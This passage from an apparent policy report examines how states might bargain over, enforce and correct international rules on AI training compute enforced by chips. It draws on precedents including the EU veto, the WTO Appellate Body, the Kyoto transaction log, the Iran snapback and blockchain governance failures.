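Under an ordinary treaty, D's government gets two chances to protect its company. It can argue for a weaker rule, and if it loses, it can delay the law or interpret it in the company's favor. If chips will enforce the result, D has only the first chance, so it has good reason to fight harder over the terms.

### Holding out for a better deal

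In Maggi and Morelli's model, as in much of the theory of international cooperation, states cooperate more easily when they care more about the future. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) pointed out that states first have to agree on the terms of cooperation, and that caring more about the future can make this harder.

In the model's first phase, two states must choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each waits for the other to give in, and meanwhile both go without the benefits of cooperation. In the second phase, they carry out the deal they chose, and if either cheats, cooperation ends for good.

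Suppose that the first state gets $x$ a year from the deal it prefers and $y$ from the other, while the second state gets $1-x$ or $1-y$. Going without a deal costs them $c_1$ and $c_2$ a year. The discount rate $r$ is low if they care a lot about the future. The winner gains an extra $x-y$ every year, which is worth $(x-y)/r$ in total. If neither state gives in at the start, the average delay is

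$$\frac{x-y}{r\,[1+c_1+c_2-(x-y)]}.$$

In Fearon's numerical example, $x$ is 1, $y$ is 0 and both costs are 5, so compared with having no deal, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one. The average delay is one year at a discount rate of 10%, two years at 5%, and five years at 2%. Patient states have more to gain from winning and lose less by waiting. For similar reasons, states hold out longer over an agreement they expect to last.

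Better enforcement can also give them more to fight over. In the second phase, suppose that a state gets a share $z$ of the yearly gains, that cheating would bring it $a$ a year instead, and that the other side would take $\Delta$ years to notice and respond. The state keeps the deal only if

$$r\Delta \leq \ln\frac{a+c}{a-z}.$$

A state with a small share is more tempted to cheat, so only fairly equal deals will last if detection is slow. For example, let $a$ be 3, both states' costs 0.5 and the discount rate 10%. The table's last column assumes each side holds out for the most unequal deal that would still last.

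| Time to detect cheating and respond | Smallest share a state would accept without cheating | Average delay in reaching a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 41% | 1.0 years |
| 2 years | 13% | 5.8 years |
| 1 year | None | 10 years |

These inputs are invented, but they show how enforcement could weaken D's bargaining position. Under an ordinary treaty, D can say that its parliament would never keep to such a one-sided deal. That argument is much weaker if the chips will apply the deal whatever parliament thinks.

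The model allows only two deals, but real negotiators can usually find a compromise between them. Fearon acknowledges that theory gives no clear answer when many compromises are possible. If each side knows how much delay hurts the other, they should typically settle at once. If not, a state may still hold out to show that it can withstand the delay. In a larger group, a state that holds out also risks being left out of a deal among the others. This threat might work on D, but it would be less convincing against the United States or China, since an agreement on AI chips would achieve little without them.

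A single limit on training runs may not be worth a long fight, because the members can change it when the ruleset expires. The voting rule and the list of signers would probably last much longer, so states are likely to bargain hardest when they write the founding treaty.

### Trade rounds and the arms race

Fearon's trade evidence comes from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), under which governments negotiated lower trade barriers in rounds lasting years. In the Kennedy Round, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, shortly before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that they bargained so hard because they expected the agreement to bind them.

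In arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, better monitoring moved the dispute from cheating to the terms. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to admit American inspectors because it expected them to spy, and without inspections the American government used the talks mainly for propaganda. In 1963, after six years of failing to agree on inspections for a complete test ban, the two countries banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, where each could easily detect the other's tests. Satellites later made it possible to monitor missiles too, and the main obstacles in the SALT I talks were which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

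Even in the 1950s, American leaders may have been holding out for better terms. In a 1955 memo, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the bargaining power this gave it for little in return. Some historians of the period think instead that many officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could get.

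Fearon presents these cases as a preliminary assessment, not a test. Trade rounds also take a long time because they are complicated and governments need time to win support at home. The cases may also make cheating look less important than it is because, as Downs and colleagues argued, governments tend to avoid deals they expect to fail.

### When one side expects to become stronger

Researchers cannot easily measure how much a government cares about the future, but they can control how long an experimental game is likely to last. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) did this with 72 students, who played in pairs for money. In each round, one player proposed how to divide a prize of one point. If the other player rejected the offer, both lost 0.2 points and entered a lottery, and the winner kept the whole prize in that round and every later one.

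The proposer had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70% chance after that. Each round had a 70% chance of leading to another for half the students and a 30% chance for the rest.

In the longer game, the responder could expect about 2.1 points from the lottery in the first round. Accepting even the entire first prize would bring only about 1.6, because the proposer would become stronger and make much worse offers afterward, so the responder should reject any offer. In the shorter game, the future mattered less, and the responder should have accepted an offer of 73% of the first prize.

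After some practice, responders rejected 63% of first-round offers in the longer game and 51% in the shorter one, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance ($p = 0.08$). The effect was clearer among offers of at least 0.7, where they rejected 61% in the longer game and 35% in the shorter one. The model predicted the size of offers less accurately. In the shorter game, offers averaged 0.63 even after practice, which helps to explain why responders rejected so many.

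These deals broke down because the proposer could not make a binding promise, a problem that automatic enforcement might solve. In the longer game, both players would do better than in the first-round lottery if the proposer could commit to giving the responder between 64% and 76% of every prize. Similarly, a country with a fast-growing AI industry might sign a ruleset that guaranteed a weaker country a share of the permitted computing power. But the weaker country could rely on that guarantee only if the others could not vote to remove it later, so it would want a veto over at least that part of the ruleset.

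### How European governments gained a veto

The best-known historical argument about binding rules and vetoes concerns the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union that six countries founded in 1957. *The Transformation of Europe* (Weiler, 1991) borrows the terms "exit" and "voice" from the economist Albert Hirschman. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice), and they want more voice when exit becomes harder.

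Leaving the Community was hardly a realistic option for its members, but at first they could practise selective exit, which meant staying in while avoiding some of their obligations. The European Court of Justice made this much harder with two doctrines. Under direct effect, introduced in 1963, a clear and complete Community rule is part of the law in every member state, so people can rely on it in national courts. Under supremacy, introduced in 1964, a Community rule overrides any conflicting national law, even one that parliament passes later.

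National courts gave these doctrines their force. A judge who was unsure what a Community rule meant could ask the European Court and would then apply the answer in a national judgment. On its own, the European Court could only declare that a government had broken the rules, but Weiler thought a government in a Western democracy could not disobey its own courts.

In the same period, governments took more control over how the Community made its rules. The founding treaty provided for majority voting in more areas from 1 January 1966. France objected and boycotted meetings of the Council of Ministers from mid-1965, in the "empty chair crisis". The Luxembourg Compromise ended the boycott in January 1966. The other five governments promised to try to find, within a reasonable time, a solution everyone could accept whenever a majority could outvote a state on a matter of "very important interests".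 France insisted that discussion of such matters had to continue until everyone agreed.

The text only recorded this disagreement. But *Not dead yet. Revisiting the 'Luxembourg Veto' and its Foundations* (2017), a law journal editorial, explains that ministers then went much further than the text required, deciding almost everything by consensus until the late 1980s.

Governments also gained influence before and after the vote. Their leaders set priorities, and their experts helped work out the details. The European Commission, which proposed new laws, began to negotiate informally with national representatives before it made a formal proposal. Committees of national officials then supervised how the Commission carried out decisions.

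Weiler argues that governments wanted control over rules they could no longer ignore, and that having this control made them more willing to accept the Court's doctrines. The United Nations similarly allows vetoes over the Security Council's binding resolutions but not over the General Assembly's, which are mostly non-binding.

However, strong enforcement combined with vetoes made some governments afraid to agree to anything. If the Community set a limit on lead in petrol, for example, no country could later adopt a stricter one without the consent of all the other members, who numbered eleven by 1986. From 1987, the Single European Act extended majority voting, and proposals that would once have waited for years could become law within months. Binding rules therefore don't always lead to more vetoes, since European governments kept the rules and gave up many of their vetoes when deadlock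 became harmful enough.

### Did binding law cause the veto?

Weiler does not claim that France began its boycott because of the Court's rulings, and admits that hard proof of a connection is difficult to find. One piece of evidence is a 1975 paper on the terms of membership, in which the British government explained that Community law applies directly in member countries and immediately reassured readers that each government can block decisions that threaten its important interests. By then, at least one government was presenting the veto as a safeguard, but this is weak evidence of French motives ten years earlier.

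The dates also make a direct link doubtful. The treaty had set the timetable for majority voting before the Court made either ruling. France's highest administrative court did not accept supremacy until 1989, so in 1965 the French government could still expect some protection from its own judges.

Historians emphasise other disputes. Van Middelaar (2008), in *Spanning the River*, describes a Commission package on agriculture, which the Council debated from 28 to 30 June 1965, just before the boycott. Ludlow (1999), in *Challenging French leadership in Europe*, argues that the root cause was a conflict over the Community's programme and, more deeply, over who should lead it. Majority voting mattered to France but was only part of a wider struggle.

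The 2017 editorial gives almost the opposite explanation to Weiler's, arguing that an informal veto survives because the EU depends on national governments to carry out its decisions. In September 2015, the Council outvoted Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Romania on a plan to relocate 160,000 refugees. Slovakia's prime minister said he would not implement it, and in the end hardly any member state did. According to the editorial, the EU cannot risk outvoting a government that is firmly opposed and unable or unwilling to comply.

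Weiler's argument and the editorial's can both be right, because the first explains why a state that expects to lose votes wants a veto and the second explains why the majority respects it. Chip enforcement would give the state more reason to want a veto and the majority less reason to respect it, so D should insist on a formal veto before it installs the chips.

A formal veto would also be easier to abuse than the European one. D could withhold its signature from an update without anyone's support, whereas the European veto works only if enough other governments support the state that invokes it. In 1982 France and Ireland refused to support a British veto because Britain's complaint had nothing to do with the decision under discussion. In 2014 Britain wanted to stop Jean-Claude Juncker from becoming president of the Commission, and the French president replied that no vital interest was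 at stake.

### The empty seats at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced GATT as the main trade body in 1995, removed a different kind of veto. Under GATT, a panel's ruling on a trade dispute became binding only if every member agreed to adopt it, so the loser could block it. Under the WTO's rules, members adopt a ruling unless all of them object, including the winner. To protect losers from mistaken rulings, the WTO also let them appeal to a seven-member Appellate Body.

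This made the adoption of a ruling automatic, but the losing government still has to carry it out by changing its policy. If it refuses, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate with tariffs or other trade restrictions.

Members still had to agree unanimously on who would sit on the Appellate Body. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of one member, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments. In December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needed to hear an appeal. The last member's term ended in November 2020, and the seats have been empty since. A proposal to start filling them had the support of 130 members, but by early 2025 the United States had rejected it more than 80 times.

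A government that loses before a World Trade Organization panel can now file an appeal that nobody can hear, which stops the ruling from becoming binding. Indonesia did so in 2022 after losing a case over nickel exports, and the United States did so in January 2023 over its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The European Union, China and several other members agreed in 2020 to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the agreement binds only those that join.

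This looks like Weiler's pattern, since a powerful state that could no longer block rulings took control of who made them, but the United States lived with automatic adoption for more than twenty years before it shut the system down. It had more specific complaints, including that the Appellate Body went beyond the text of the agreements, missed deadlines and treated its earlier decisions as precedents. It had repeatedly lost cases about how it calculated duties on unfairly cheap imports. Many American officials also thought the rules dealt badly with Chinese subsidies, and the first Trump administration was hostile to international organisations in general.

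Automatic adoption made these complaints more serious because the United States could not block the rulings it disliked. But automatic adoption cannot be the whole explanation, since the European Union also lost important cases and still defended the Appellate Body.

The WTO's record on new agreements is at least consistent with Fearon's model. Members began a broad round of negotiations in Doha in 2001 and never completed it. They were negotiating over commitments that other countries could enforce more easily than before. But there were also more members to satisfy, and China's rapid growth changed what many of them wanted.

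A chip agreement could have similar weak points. Even if D could not block an update, it might be able to block the appointment of inspectors or the replacement of a signing key if the founders had left those decisions to consensus.

### Why the best rule for the group may be bad for one member

The history seems to conflict with Maggi and Morelli's finding that enforcement makes majority rule workable, but their model assumes that no member knows which side it will usually be on.

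To see what changes when one member does know, suppose that in the earlier five-state example D expects to favour only 20% of proposals, while each of the other four still favours 70% and the gains and losses stay the same.

| Voting rule, with full enforcement | D's average payoff | Average payoff of each other state |
|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 5 | −0.31 | 0.24 |
| 3 of 5, including D | 0.11 | 0.04 |
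| All 5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Majority rule still gives the group the highest total gains, but D would be better off with no voting body at all. In this example, a state prefers majority rule to unanimity only if it expects to favour more than about 56% of proposals, so D's demand for a veto is compatible with the theory. D has no reason to accept majority rule unless it gets some of the gains.

The other four could pay D to give up its veto. If each paid about 0.10 per decision, D would do as well as with the veto, and each of the four would keep about 0.14, more than three times what it would get if D kept its veto.

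D would have to trust them to keep paying, since four governments would have to approve the money every year. An extra computing allowance in the ruleset would take effect automatically, but A, B and C could later vote to remove it. The members could prevent this by requiring D's signature for any change to the allowance, while D gave up its veto over everything else. D would then be in much the same position as the weaker player in Tingley's game would be if the proposer could make a binding promise.

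### Where the bargaining would move

If D cannot get a veto, it will look for influence before the vote. Drafting updates would be an obvious target. A signature covers a whole file, so a state cannot sign the parts it likes and reject the rest. Whoever writes the file can choose any version that would get enough signatures.

The European Commission has a similar advantage under majority voting. Governments can amend its proposals only unanimously, but the Commission can change them at any time. It can therefore look for a compromise that a majority will accept, even when no government's amendment has unanimous support. In a chip agreement, the engineers who draft updates could have similar power. If D can't persuade A, B and C to raise the limit on training runs, it might still persuade the engineers to count fewer kinds of computation towards that limit.

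These negotiations could be harder for the public to follow than a law that goes through parliament. Weiler points out that once Community rules became binding, national parliaments could no longer change them when implementing them. To influence the rules, parliaments would have had to control their ministers before the vote, and they mostly could not. The change therefore gave governments more power over their own parliaments and weakened groups that relied on parliaments to represent them, such as consumers and environmentalists. If states updated chip rules every few months, parliaments would have even less time to examine each proposal.

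States might also keep their most sensitive disagreements out of the ruleset. *Coping with Exit, Evasion, and Subversion in EU Law* (Dawson, 2020) finds that in areas such as migration and economic policy, EU governments increasingly use guidelines, informal declarations and agreements outside EU law, which are harder for courts to supervise. Some governments have also begun to disobey their own courts or influence who sits on them, which Weiler had not expected. In a chip agreement, the members might put a limit on training runs into the ruleset but deal with military uses of AI in a separate declaration, which each government would decide for itself how to carry out.

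## What happened when international penalties were made automatic?

No group of states has yet enforced a vote through chips, but governments have tried several times to make penalties against one another automatic. The closest precedent is carbon trading under the Kyoto Protocol, where a computer system checked every international transfer. For UN sanctions on Iran and European Union fines for overspending, governments reversed the voting rule so that a penalty would follow unless enough members voted to stop it. The results depended largely on who still had to act after the decision.

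### How the Kyoto log checked transfers

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. Each country received units, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent amount of another gas. A country that expected to exceed its limit could buy units from another country, or earn them by paying for projects that cut emissions abroad. In the end, each country had to "retire" enough units to cover its emissions by moving them to an account where nobody could use them again.

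The units existed only as entries in electronic registries, most of which belonged to national governments. The secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) ran the international transaction log, a central system that connected the registries. The log verified transactions in real time, according to UNFCCC's *Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol* (2025). UNFCCC's *Report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2025) gives an average transaction time of 1.1 seconds for the log's last full year of reporting.

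UNFCCC's *Checks to be performed by the international transaction log* (2005) describes the design. To sell units abroad, a country's registry sent the transaction log a proposal listing the units' serial numbers. The log first checked that the message was authentic and complete. It then checked the proposal against the treaty's rules, including whether the seller held the units and whether both countries were eligible to trade. If the proposal passed, the log forwarded it to the buyer's registry. If it failed, the log returned an error code, and the seller's registry had to terminate the transaction.

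The log could not stop a transfer by itself, because the seller's own software had to carry out the termination. A government could in principle have ignored the error and altered its own records. But the registries could communicate only through the log, so the buyer would have received nothing. The log would also have rejected any later transaction involving the same units until somebody resolved the mismatch.

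Suspensions used the same checks. The enforcement branch, part of the treaty's compliance committee, decided whether a country met the conditions for trading. In the 2005 design, the secretariat entered the decision in a database, and an electronic link passed it to the log. From then on the log rejected the country's transfers, and no other government had to do anything. (The treaty made an exception for credits from some projects that independent inspectors had verified.)

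### Whether the log stopped anyone

The best evidence comes from Bulgaria, which the branch suspended on 28 June 2010 because of faults in its emissions accounting. *Standard Independent Assessment Report* (Pieters 2011), a review for the UNFCCC secretariat, found that Bulgaria had proposed transfers on 29 June, the day the suspension took effect in its registry. The transfers failed with code 5101, which meant that the seller was not eligible to trade. Bulgaria originally reported no failed transactions for that year and supplied a list only after the reviewers compared its report with the log's records.

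The review contains one contradiction. An entry in the first half, which Pieters completed in June 2011, indicates that some faulty Bulgarian transactions had not been terminated or cancelled, but it does not identify them. The second half, from August, deals specifically with the code 5101 transfers and records that they were terminated. The log therefore very probably blocked a suspended state, although nothing suggests that Bulgaria tried to get around it.

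Greece was the first country to lose its trading rights, but we can learn less about the log from its case. Its registry joined the system only on 16 October 2008, according to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2008), so the log had no Greek transfers to refuse during the first six months of the suspension.

The branch suspended at least six countries during the treaty's first period:

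| Country | Suspended | Restored | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | April 2008 | November 2008 | 7 |
| Croatia | November 2009 | February 2012 | 26 |
| Bulgaria | June 2010 | February 2011 | 7 |
| Romania | August 2011 | July 2012 | 10½ |
| Ukraine | October 2011 | March 2012 | 5 |
| Lithuania | December 2011 | October 2012 | 10 |

Most of these cases concerned bookkeeping. Greece had moved its emissions accounting from a contractor to a ministry, then given part of the work to another contractor. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) describes reviewers who could not tell whether the new staff were competent or what their predecessors had taught them. Greece had also submitted one annual inventory seven months late. The branch took three and a half months to reach a final decision. Greece submitted a repair plan in July 2008, and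 the branch asked for a revised one in October before restoring the country's rights in November.

Croatia's case lasted much longer because its government disputed the rule itself. It believed that its history as part of Yugoslavia entitled it to a larger emissions allowance, and it appealed the decision. Automatic blocking gave Croatia a reason to settle, but it held out for more than two years before giving way.

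### What the suspended countries lost

A suspended country could not trade units with other countries or use the faster procedure for approving credits from its own projects. Suspension mostly delayed sales, according to Mondaq's *Three Central And Eastern European Countries Suspended From Kyoto Protocol Carbon Trading* (2011). Romania had about 300 million spare units, which would have been worth €3 billion at the 2008 peak price of around €10 each. By 2011 the price had collapsed and the main buyers had largely stopped buying. Analysts expected the suspensions to delay about three million project credits from Ukraine and one million from Romania.

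Ukraine also had time to prepare. The branch published a preliminary finding on 25 August 2011 and confirmed it on 12 October. After news of the likely suspension spread, the Ukrainian government handed out more than 14 million units to 13 projects. This was legal, because the log checked a country's eligibility at the moment of transfer. D's company could use the last weeks of an old ruleset in the same way.

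### The penalty for missing an emission limit

Suspension was a penalty for poor accounting, but a country that exceeded its emission limit faced a heavier one, at least on paper. For each tonne over the limit, the branch would deduct 1.3 tonnes from the country's allowance for the next period. It would also bar the country from selling units until it could show that it would meet its next limit.

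The deduction worked like a loan at 30% interest, which a country could avoid repaying by having no limit in the next period. Canada, which avoided it by leaving the treaty, had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2010 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, and said that buying enough units to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The treaty required one year's notice, so the withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first period ended, and the branch never assessed whether Canada had met its limit.

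Canada had responded differently to a smaller problem. In April 2008 the branch received a complaint that Canada lacked a proper registry. The secretariat issued an assessment of the new registry on 12 June, and the branch dropped the case three days later. Setting up a registry cost Canada very little compared with meeting its emission limit.

The branch has recently ordered the 1.3-for-1 deduction only once, against Liechtenstein, a country of about 40,000 people. Liechtenstein held enough units to cover its emissions of 1,558,777 tonnes for the second period, from 2013 to 2020, but retired none of them before the September 2023 deadline. Its government blamed staff changes and problems accessing its registry. In UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2025), the branch counted all the emissions as excess, which implied a deduction of about 2.03 million tonnes. But UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2025)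 notes that there was no third period, so there was no future allowance to reduce.

By then Liechtenstein was willing to retire the units, but an automatic check in the log blocked late retirements, so the branch had to invite the log's administrator to make an exception. Liechtenstein completed the transaction on 9 September 2025, exactly two years after the deadline, and UNFCCC's *Decision on resolution of the question of implementation with respect to Liechtenstein* (2025) closed the case.

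The log also depended on governments to keep paying for it. In October 2025 its administrator warned that the log would have to shut down because the members had not agreed on a future budget. The UNFCCC later scheduled the closure for 31 March 2026. It expected that national registries would then be unable to process most transactions in Kyoto units unless their owners changed the software, which would still require the log's approval. Chips with expiring rules would fail in a similar way if the approvers stopped signing updates, but the chips' owners could not simply rewrite the software.

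### The return of sanctions on Iran

In July 2015, the UN Security Council adopted a legal form of automatic penalty in Resolution 2231. The resolution endorsed a deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and it ended earlier UN sanctions. Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, so the negotiators created a procedure that diplomats called the snapback. If a participant in the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so each of them could in effect bring the sanctions back alone.

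The United States was the first to try the procedure. It had left the deal in 2018, but the resolution still listed it as a participant, and in August 2020 it reported a breach by Iran. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected or declined to support its claim, mostly arguing that a country that had left the deal could not use the procedure. In September the American government declared that the sanctions were back. Hardly any other government agreed, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim the next year.

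France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which were still in the deal, began the procedure again on 28 August 2025. They cited Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium and the restrictions it had placed on inspectors. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the nine votes it needed. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four. The deadline passed on the evening of 27 September, New York time, and under the text the old sanctions returned, including an arms embargo, a ban on uranium enrichment, and asset freezes on listed people and companies.

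The European Union restored its own sanctions within two days. Iran, Russia and China declared the snapback invalid, arguing that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. On 18 October, when Resolution 2231 was originally due to expire, they told the UN that all the resolution's provisions had ended. At a Council meeting in December 2025, members still disagreed about whether the resolution was in force.

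This disagreement matters because sanctions depend almost entirely on national officials. Banks must freeze accounts, customs officers must inspect cargo, and governments must refuse to sell weapons. The older resolutions also relied on a Council committee and a panel of experts to investigate violations, and Russia and China opposed reviving these bodies. The reversed vote prevented a veto from keeping the sanctions lifted, but it could not make Russian or Chinese officials enforce them. For those who accept the snapback, the restored sanctions have no expiry date, and ending them takes a new resolution that any permanent member can veto.

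If chips had enforced the rule, the failed American attempt to restore it in 2020 would have succeeded despite the objections of nearly the whole Council. This assumes that any listed participant could restore a rule and that nobody had removed the American key after 2018. Governments could ignore a claim they considered invalid, but chips would act on it automatically, so a chip agreement would need a procedure for removing a key before a similar dispute arose.

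### The fines that came to zero

The European Union also reversed a voting rule to make penalties harder to block. Its budget rules limit a government's annual deficit to 3% of the country's economic output. In November 2003 France and Germany were both over the limit, and the European Commission recommended a further step towards sanctions. The step needed a qualified majority among the finance ministers, and France and Germany found enough allies to stop it. The EU's top court later annulled the ministers' decision to put the procedure on hold, but nobody fined either country.

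After the euro debt crisis, the EU adopted a reverse majority rule in 2011. If the Commission recommended a fine on a euro country, the fine would take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers voted against it within ten days. As with the World Trade Organization's automatic adoption of rulings, a country needed many allies rather than a few to block a decision.

The system was tested in July 2016, when the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The starting point for a fine was 0.2% of output, or about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. Both governments asked for leniency. The Commission, which was allowed to consider such requests, recommended fines of zero, citing the countries' reforms and the difficult economic situation. The ministers accepted this in August. Under the reverse majority rule, a government that wanted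 to impose a fine would have needed a qualified majority to reject the Commission's proposal.

The EU has imposed smaller fines, such as the €18.9 million Spain had to pay in 2015 because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending. But the EU has usually allowed large countries some flexibility. In 2016 the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, told an interviewer that the Commission had given France more leeway on its deficit "because it is France".

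### Why the Kyoto log is an imperfect precedent

In the EU, the Commission still had to set the fine, and it set it at zero. In Iran's case, the sanctions needed no vote, but every government still had to apply them. Only the Kyoto log could apply a suspension without other governments' cooperation. This suggests that changing a voting rule mainly helps when the obstacle is a veto, while technical enforcement helps when governments might accept a decision and then fail to carry it out. A signed ruleset under the 3-of-5 rule would combine the two approaches.

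However, the log's task was easier than a chip's would be. A Kyoto unit was valuable only because other countries recognised it, so if Bulgaria had forced a transfer through its own registry, it would have altered some records but made no sale. The log was not designed to stop emissions themselves, and power stations in a suspended country could burn as much coal as before. A chip would have to stop a physical process inside a building that D controls, because D would get a working AI model from a forbidden training run even if every other country refused to recognise the model.

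The states in the log also had good reasons to cooperate. Most of the suspended countries could regain their rights by improving their accounting, and several wanted to sell units before the market disappeared. The hardest cases were largely outside the treaty. The United States never ratified it, China had no emission limit under it, Japan and Russia took on no limits for the second period, and Canada, facing a large bill, withdrew.

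A limit on AI training would affect the most powerful countries from the start, and it would cost them much more than a block on carbon trading. At the earlier figure of $83 million a month for a data centre with $4 billion of chips, a seven-month suspension like Bulgaria's would waste about $580 million of the purchase price. A government that feared losing an AI race might care far more about the lost time than the money. It would have a much stronger reason than Bulgaria did to leave the treaty, tamper with the mechanism, or threaten the officials who decide whether to use it. Six small or middle-sized countries accepted a block on their carbon trading, but that gives little indication of whether the United States or China would accept one on their most advanced AI work.

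## How could a mistaken or intolerable decision be undone?

Liechtenstein could complete its late transaction because the Kyoto log had an administrator who could make an exception. A group of states that governed chips by signature would have no such administrator. If A, B and C sign a bad ruleset, the members can correct it only by signing another one, unless they have built in another way to reverse it beforehand.

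Some errors would be slips, such as an engineer typing a limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP instead of $10^{24}$ and three governments signing the file without noticing. Other rules would do what the voters wanted but have effects they did not foresee, and D might find some rules intolerable from the start.

A rule that is too strict deprives data centres of computing time until the members sign a correction, but one that is too loose is harder to repair. This is because 10,000 H100s running at a third of peak speed can perform $10^{24}$ operations in only about three and a half days, and a later correction cannot recall a model once someone has copied it out of the governed system.

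### Why rules written in advance miss cases

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every possible situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and it is expensive to negotiate over events that will probably never happen. *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (Sklaroff, 2017) describes two ways businesses cope with this. They can use a deliberately loose term, such as a sales agent's promise to make "commercially reasonable efforts", and let a court decide later what it required. They can also choose not to enforce a term. For example, a supplier that has delivered poor goods might agree over the phone to let the customer pay 60 days late.

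A smart contract carries out its own terms by computer, so it cannot apply a term whose meaning depends on later judgement, and the parties can change the contract only in ways they wrote into the code at the start. To grant the 60 days, they would have to draft a new contract, which raises further questions, such as what happens after the next bad delivery.

Sklaroff's best example comes from the blockchain industry itself. Ripple and R3, which both develop blockchain products, used an ordinary contract for their own partnership. R3 agreed to help Ripple and to negotiate in good faith, and in return it could buy five billion of Ripple's tokens at $0.0085 each. The price then rose to about $0.20, which made the option worth roughly $1 billion, and the companies sued each other over whether R3 had done its part. A program could have delivered the tokens but could not have judged R3's good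 faith. (The lawsuit also shows how expensive a vague term can become.)

The same problem would affect a ruleset. When governments carry out a decision themselves, many people have to work out what it means for particular companies before it affects anyone. An official in E who had to write the mistaken limit of $10^{23}$ into company licences would soon hear that it stopped ordinary research, and would ask whether the members had meant it. If each of the five ministries had an independent 50% chance of noticing the error, there would be a 97% chance that at least one noticed it. With chips, reviewers would have to find the error in the file before anyone had experience of following the rule.

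### When votes run as code

In some blockchain organisations, members already vote with digital tokens and software carries out the result. Several of these organisations have had to undo something expensive.

The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the fund's code to withdraw money repeatedly. The loss was about $50 million according to DAO Wiki's *How-To withdraw funds from the withdrawal contract*, and $55 million according to O'Hara (2017) in *Smart Contracts*. The theft tested whether anyone could reverse what the code had done, although no vote had caused it. Reinsberg notes that the members had not agreed on any rule for dealing with attacks. According to Wilcke (2016) in *To fork or not to fork*, the Ethereum Foundation, which supported the blockchain's development, said that neither it nor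 any other single body could decide what to do.

The people who ran Ethereum's computers changed the ledger. Buterin (2016) reports in *Hard Fork Completed* that on 20 July about 85% of them, measured by computing power, adopted a version that moved some 12 million ether (Ethereum's currency) into a contract from which investors could reclaim their money. They could take 33 days to do this because The DAO's rules prevented the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks.

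According to Fortune (2016), sceptics objected that some influential supporters of the rewrite had invested in The DAO and stood to get their money back. A minority kept running the old ledger, which did not reverse the theft, under the name Ethereum Classic. By September its currency was worth $119 million.

Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) records that members of Compound, a lending service, passed Proposal 62, an update to how it paid rewards, with no votes against. The update took effect on 29 September 2021 and contained a bug that let some users claim far too many of the service's COMP tokens. Compound's founder said that nobody had the controls to stop the payments, and that any change needed a seven-day process. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that the delay was meant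 to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through.

A member proposed a stopgap within hours. It won its vote, but the member withdrew it because it would have broken other services that relied on Compound. The final repair took effect only on 8 October, and by then a further 202,472 tokens had been exposed to the bug. The total in BNN Bloomberg's *DeFi platform's mistaken token giveaway climbs to $160 million* seems to include tokens nobody had claimed. By Compound's count, users wrongly claimed about 363,000 tokens, worth roughly $115 million at the price on 4 October. The founder pleaded with these users and threatened them, and by mid-October they had returned about 45% of the tokens.

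Proposal 62 had gone through the same seven-day process. The delay therefore failed to catch the bug and then slowed down the repair.

Members of Juno, another blockchain, decided that an investor, Takumi Asano, had gained about three million tokens by exploiting the rules of the original distribution, and voted to move them to an account that the community controlled. The code to move them ran on 4 May 2022, a few days after the vote, and sent the tokens, then worth $36 million, to an address that nobody could use. Crypto News Australia's *Typo Sees $36 Million in Seized Whale JUNO Tokens Sent to Wrong Wallet* reports that a developer had supplied the right address with a transaction code just below it, and the programmers copied the wrong line. More than 120 operators ran the update, and none noticed the error. Members then voted to rewrite the ledger again and recover the tokens, with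 97.55% support, according to Safeheron's *Juno Unexpectedly Transferred $36 Million in Cryptocurrency to Wrong Wallet Address*.

A more recent rescue was much faster. In May 2025 a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Just over a hundred operators run Sui, and they froze about $160 million by refusing to process the thief's transactions. Within about a week they had voted to move that money without the thief's signature.

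### What carries over to states

Governments would probably make similar mistakes. A signature shows that a state approved a file, and voters in both Compound and Juno approved files that did something they did not intend. Neither a delay nor many reviewers caught the errors.

Repairs should be technically easier for states than they were for Ethereum, because a chip agreement might have five known signers, while changing Ethereum required thousands of strangers to coordinate. Sklaroff observes that identified parties who run a blockchain can undo or modify its transactions, and that the harshest criticisms of smart contracts apply less to such systems. Under the 3-of-5 rule, A, B and C could correct a typing error as soon as they found it.

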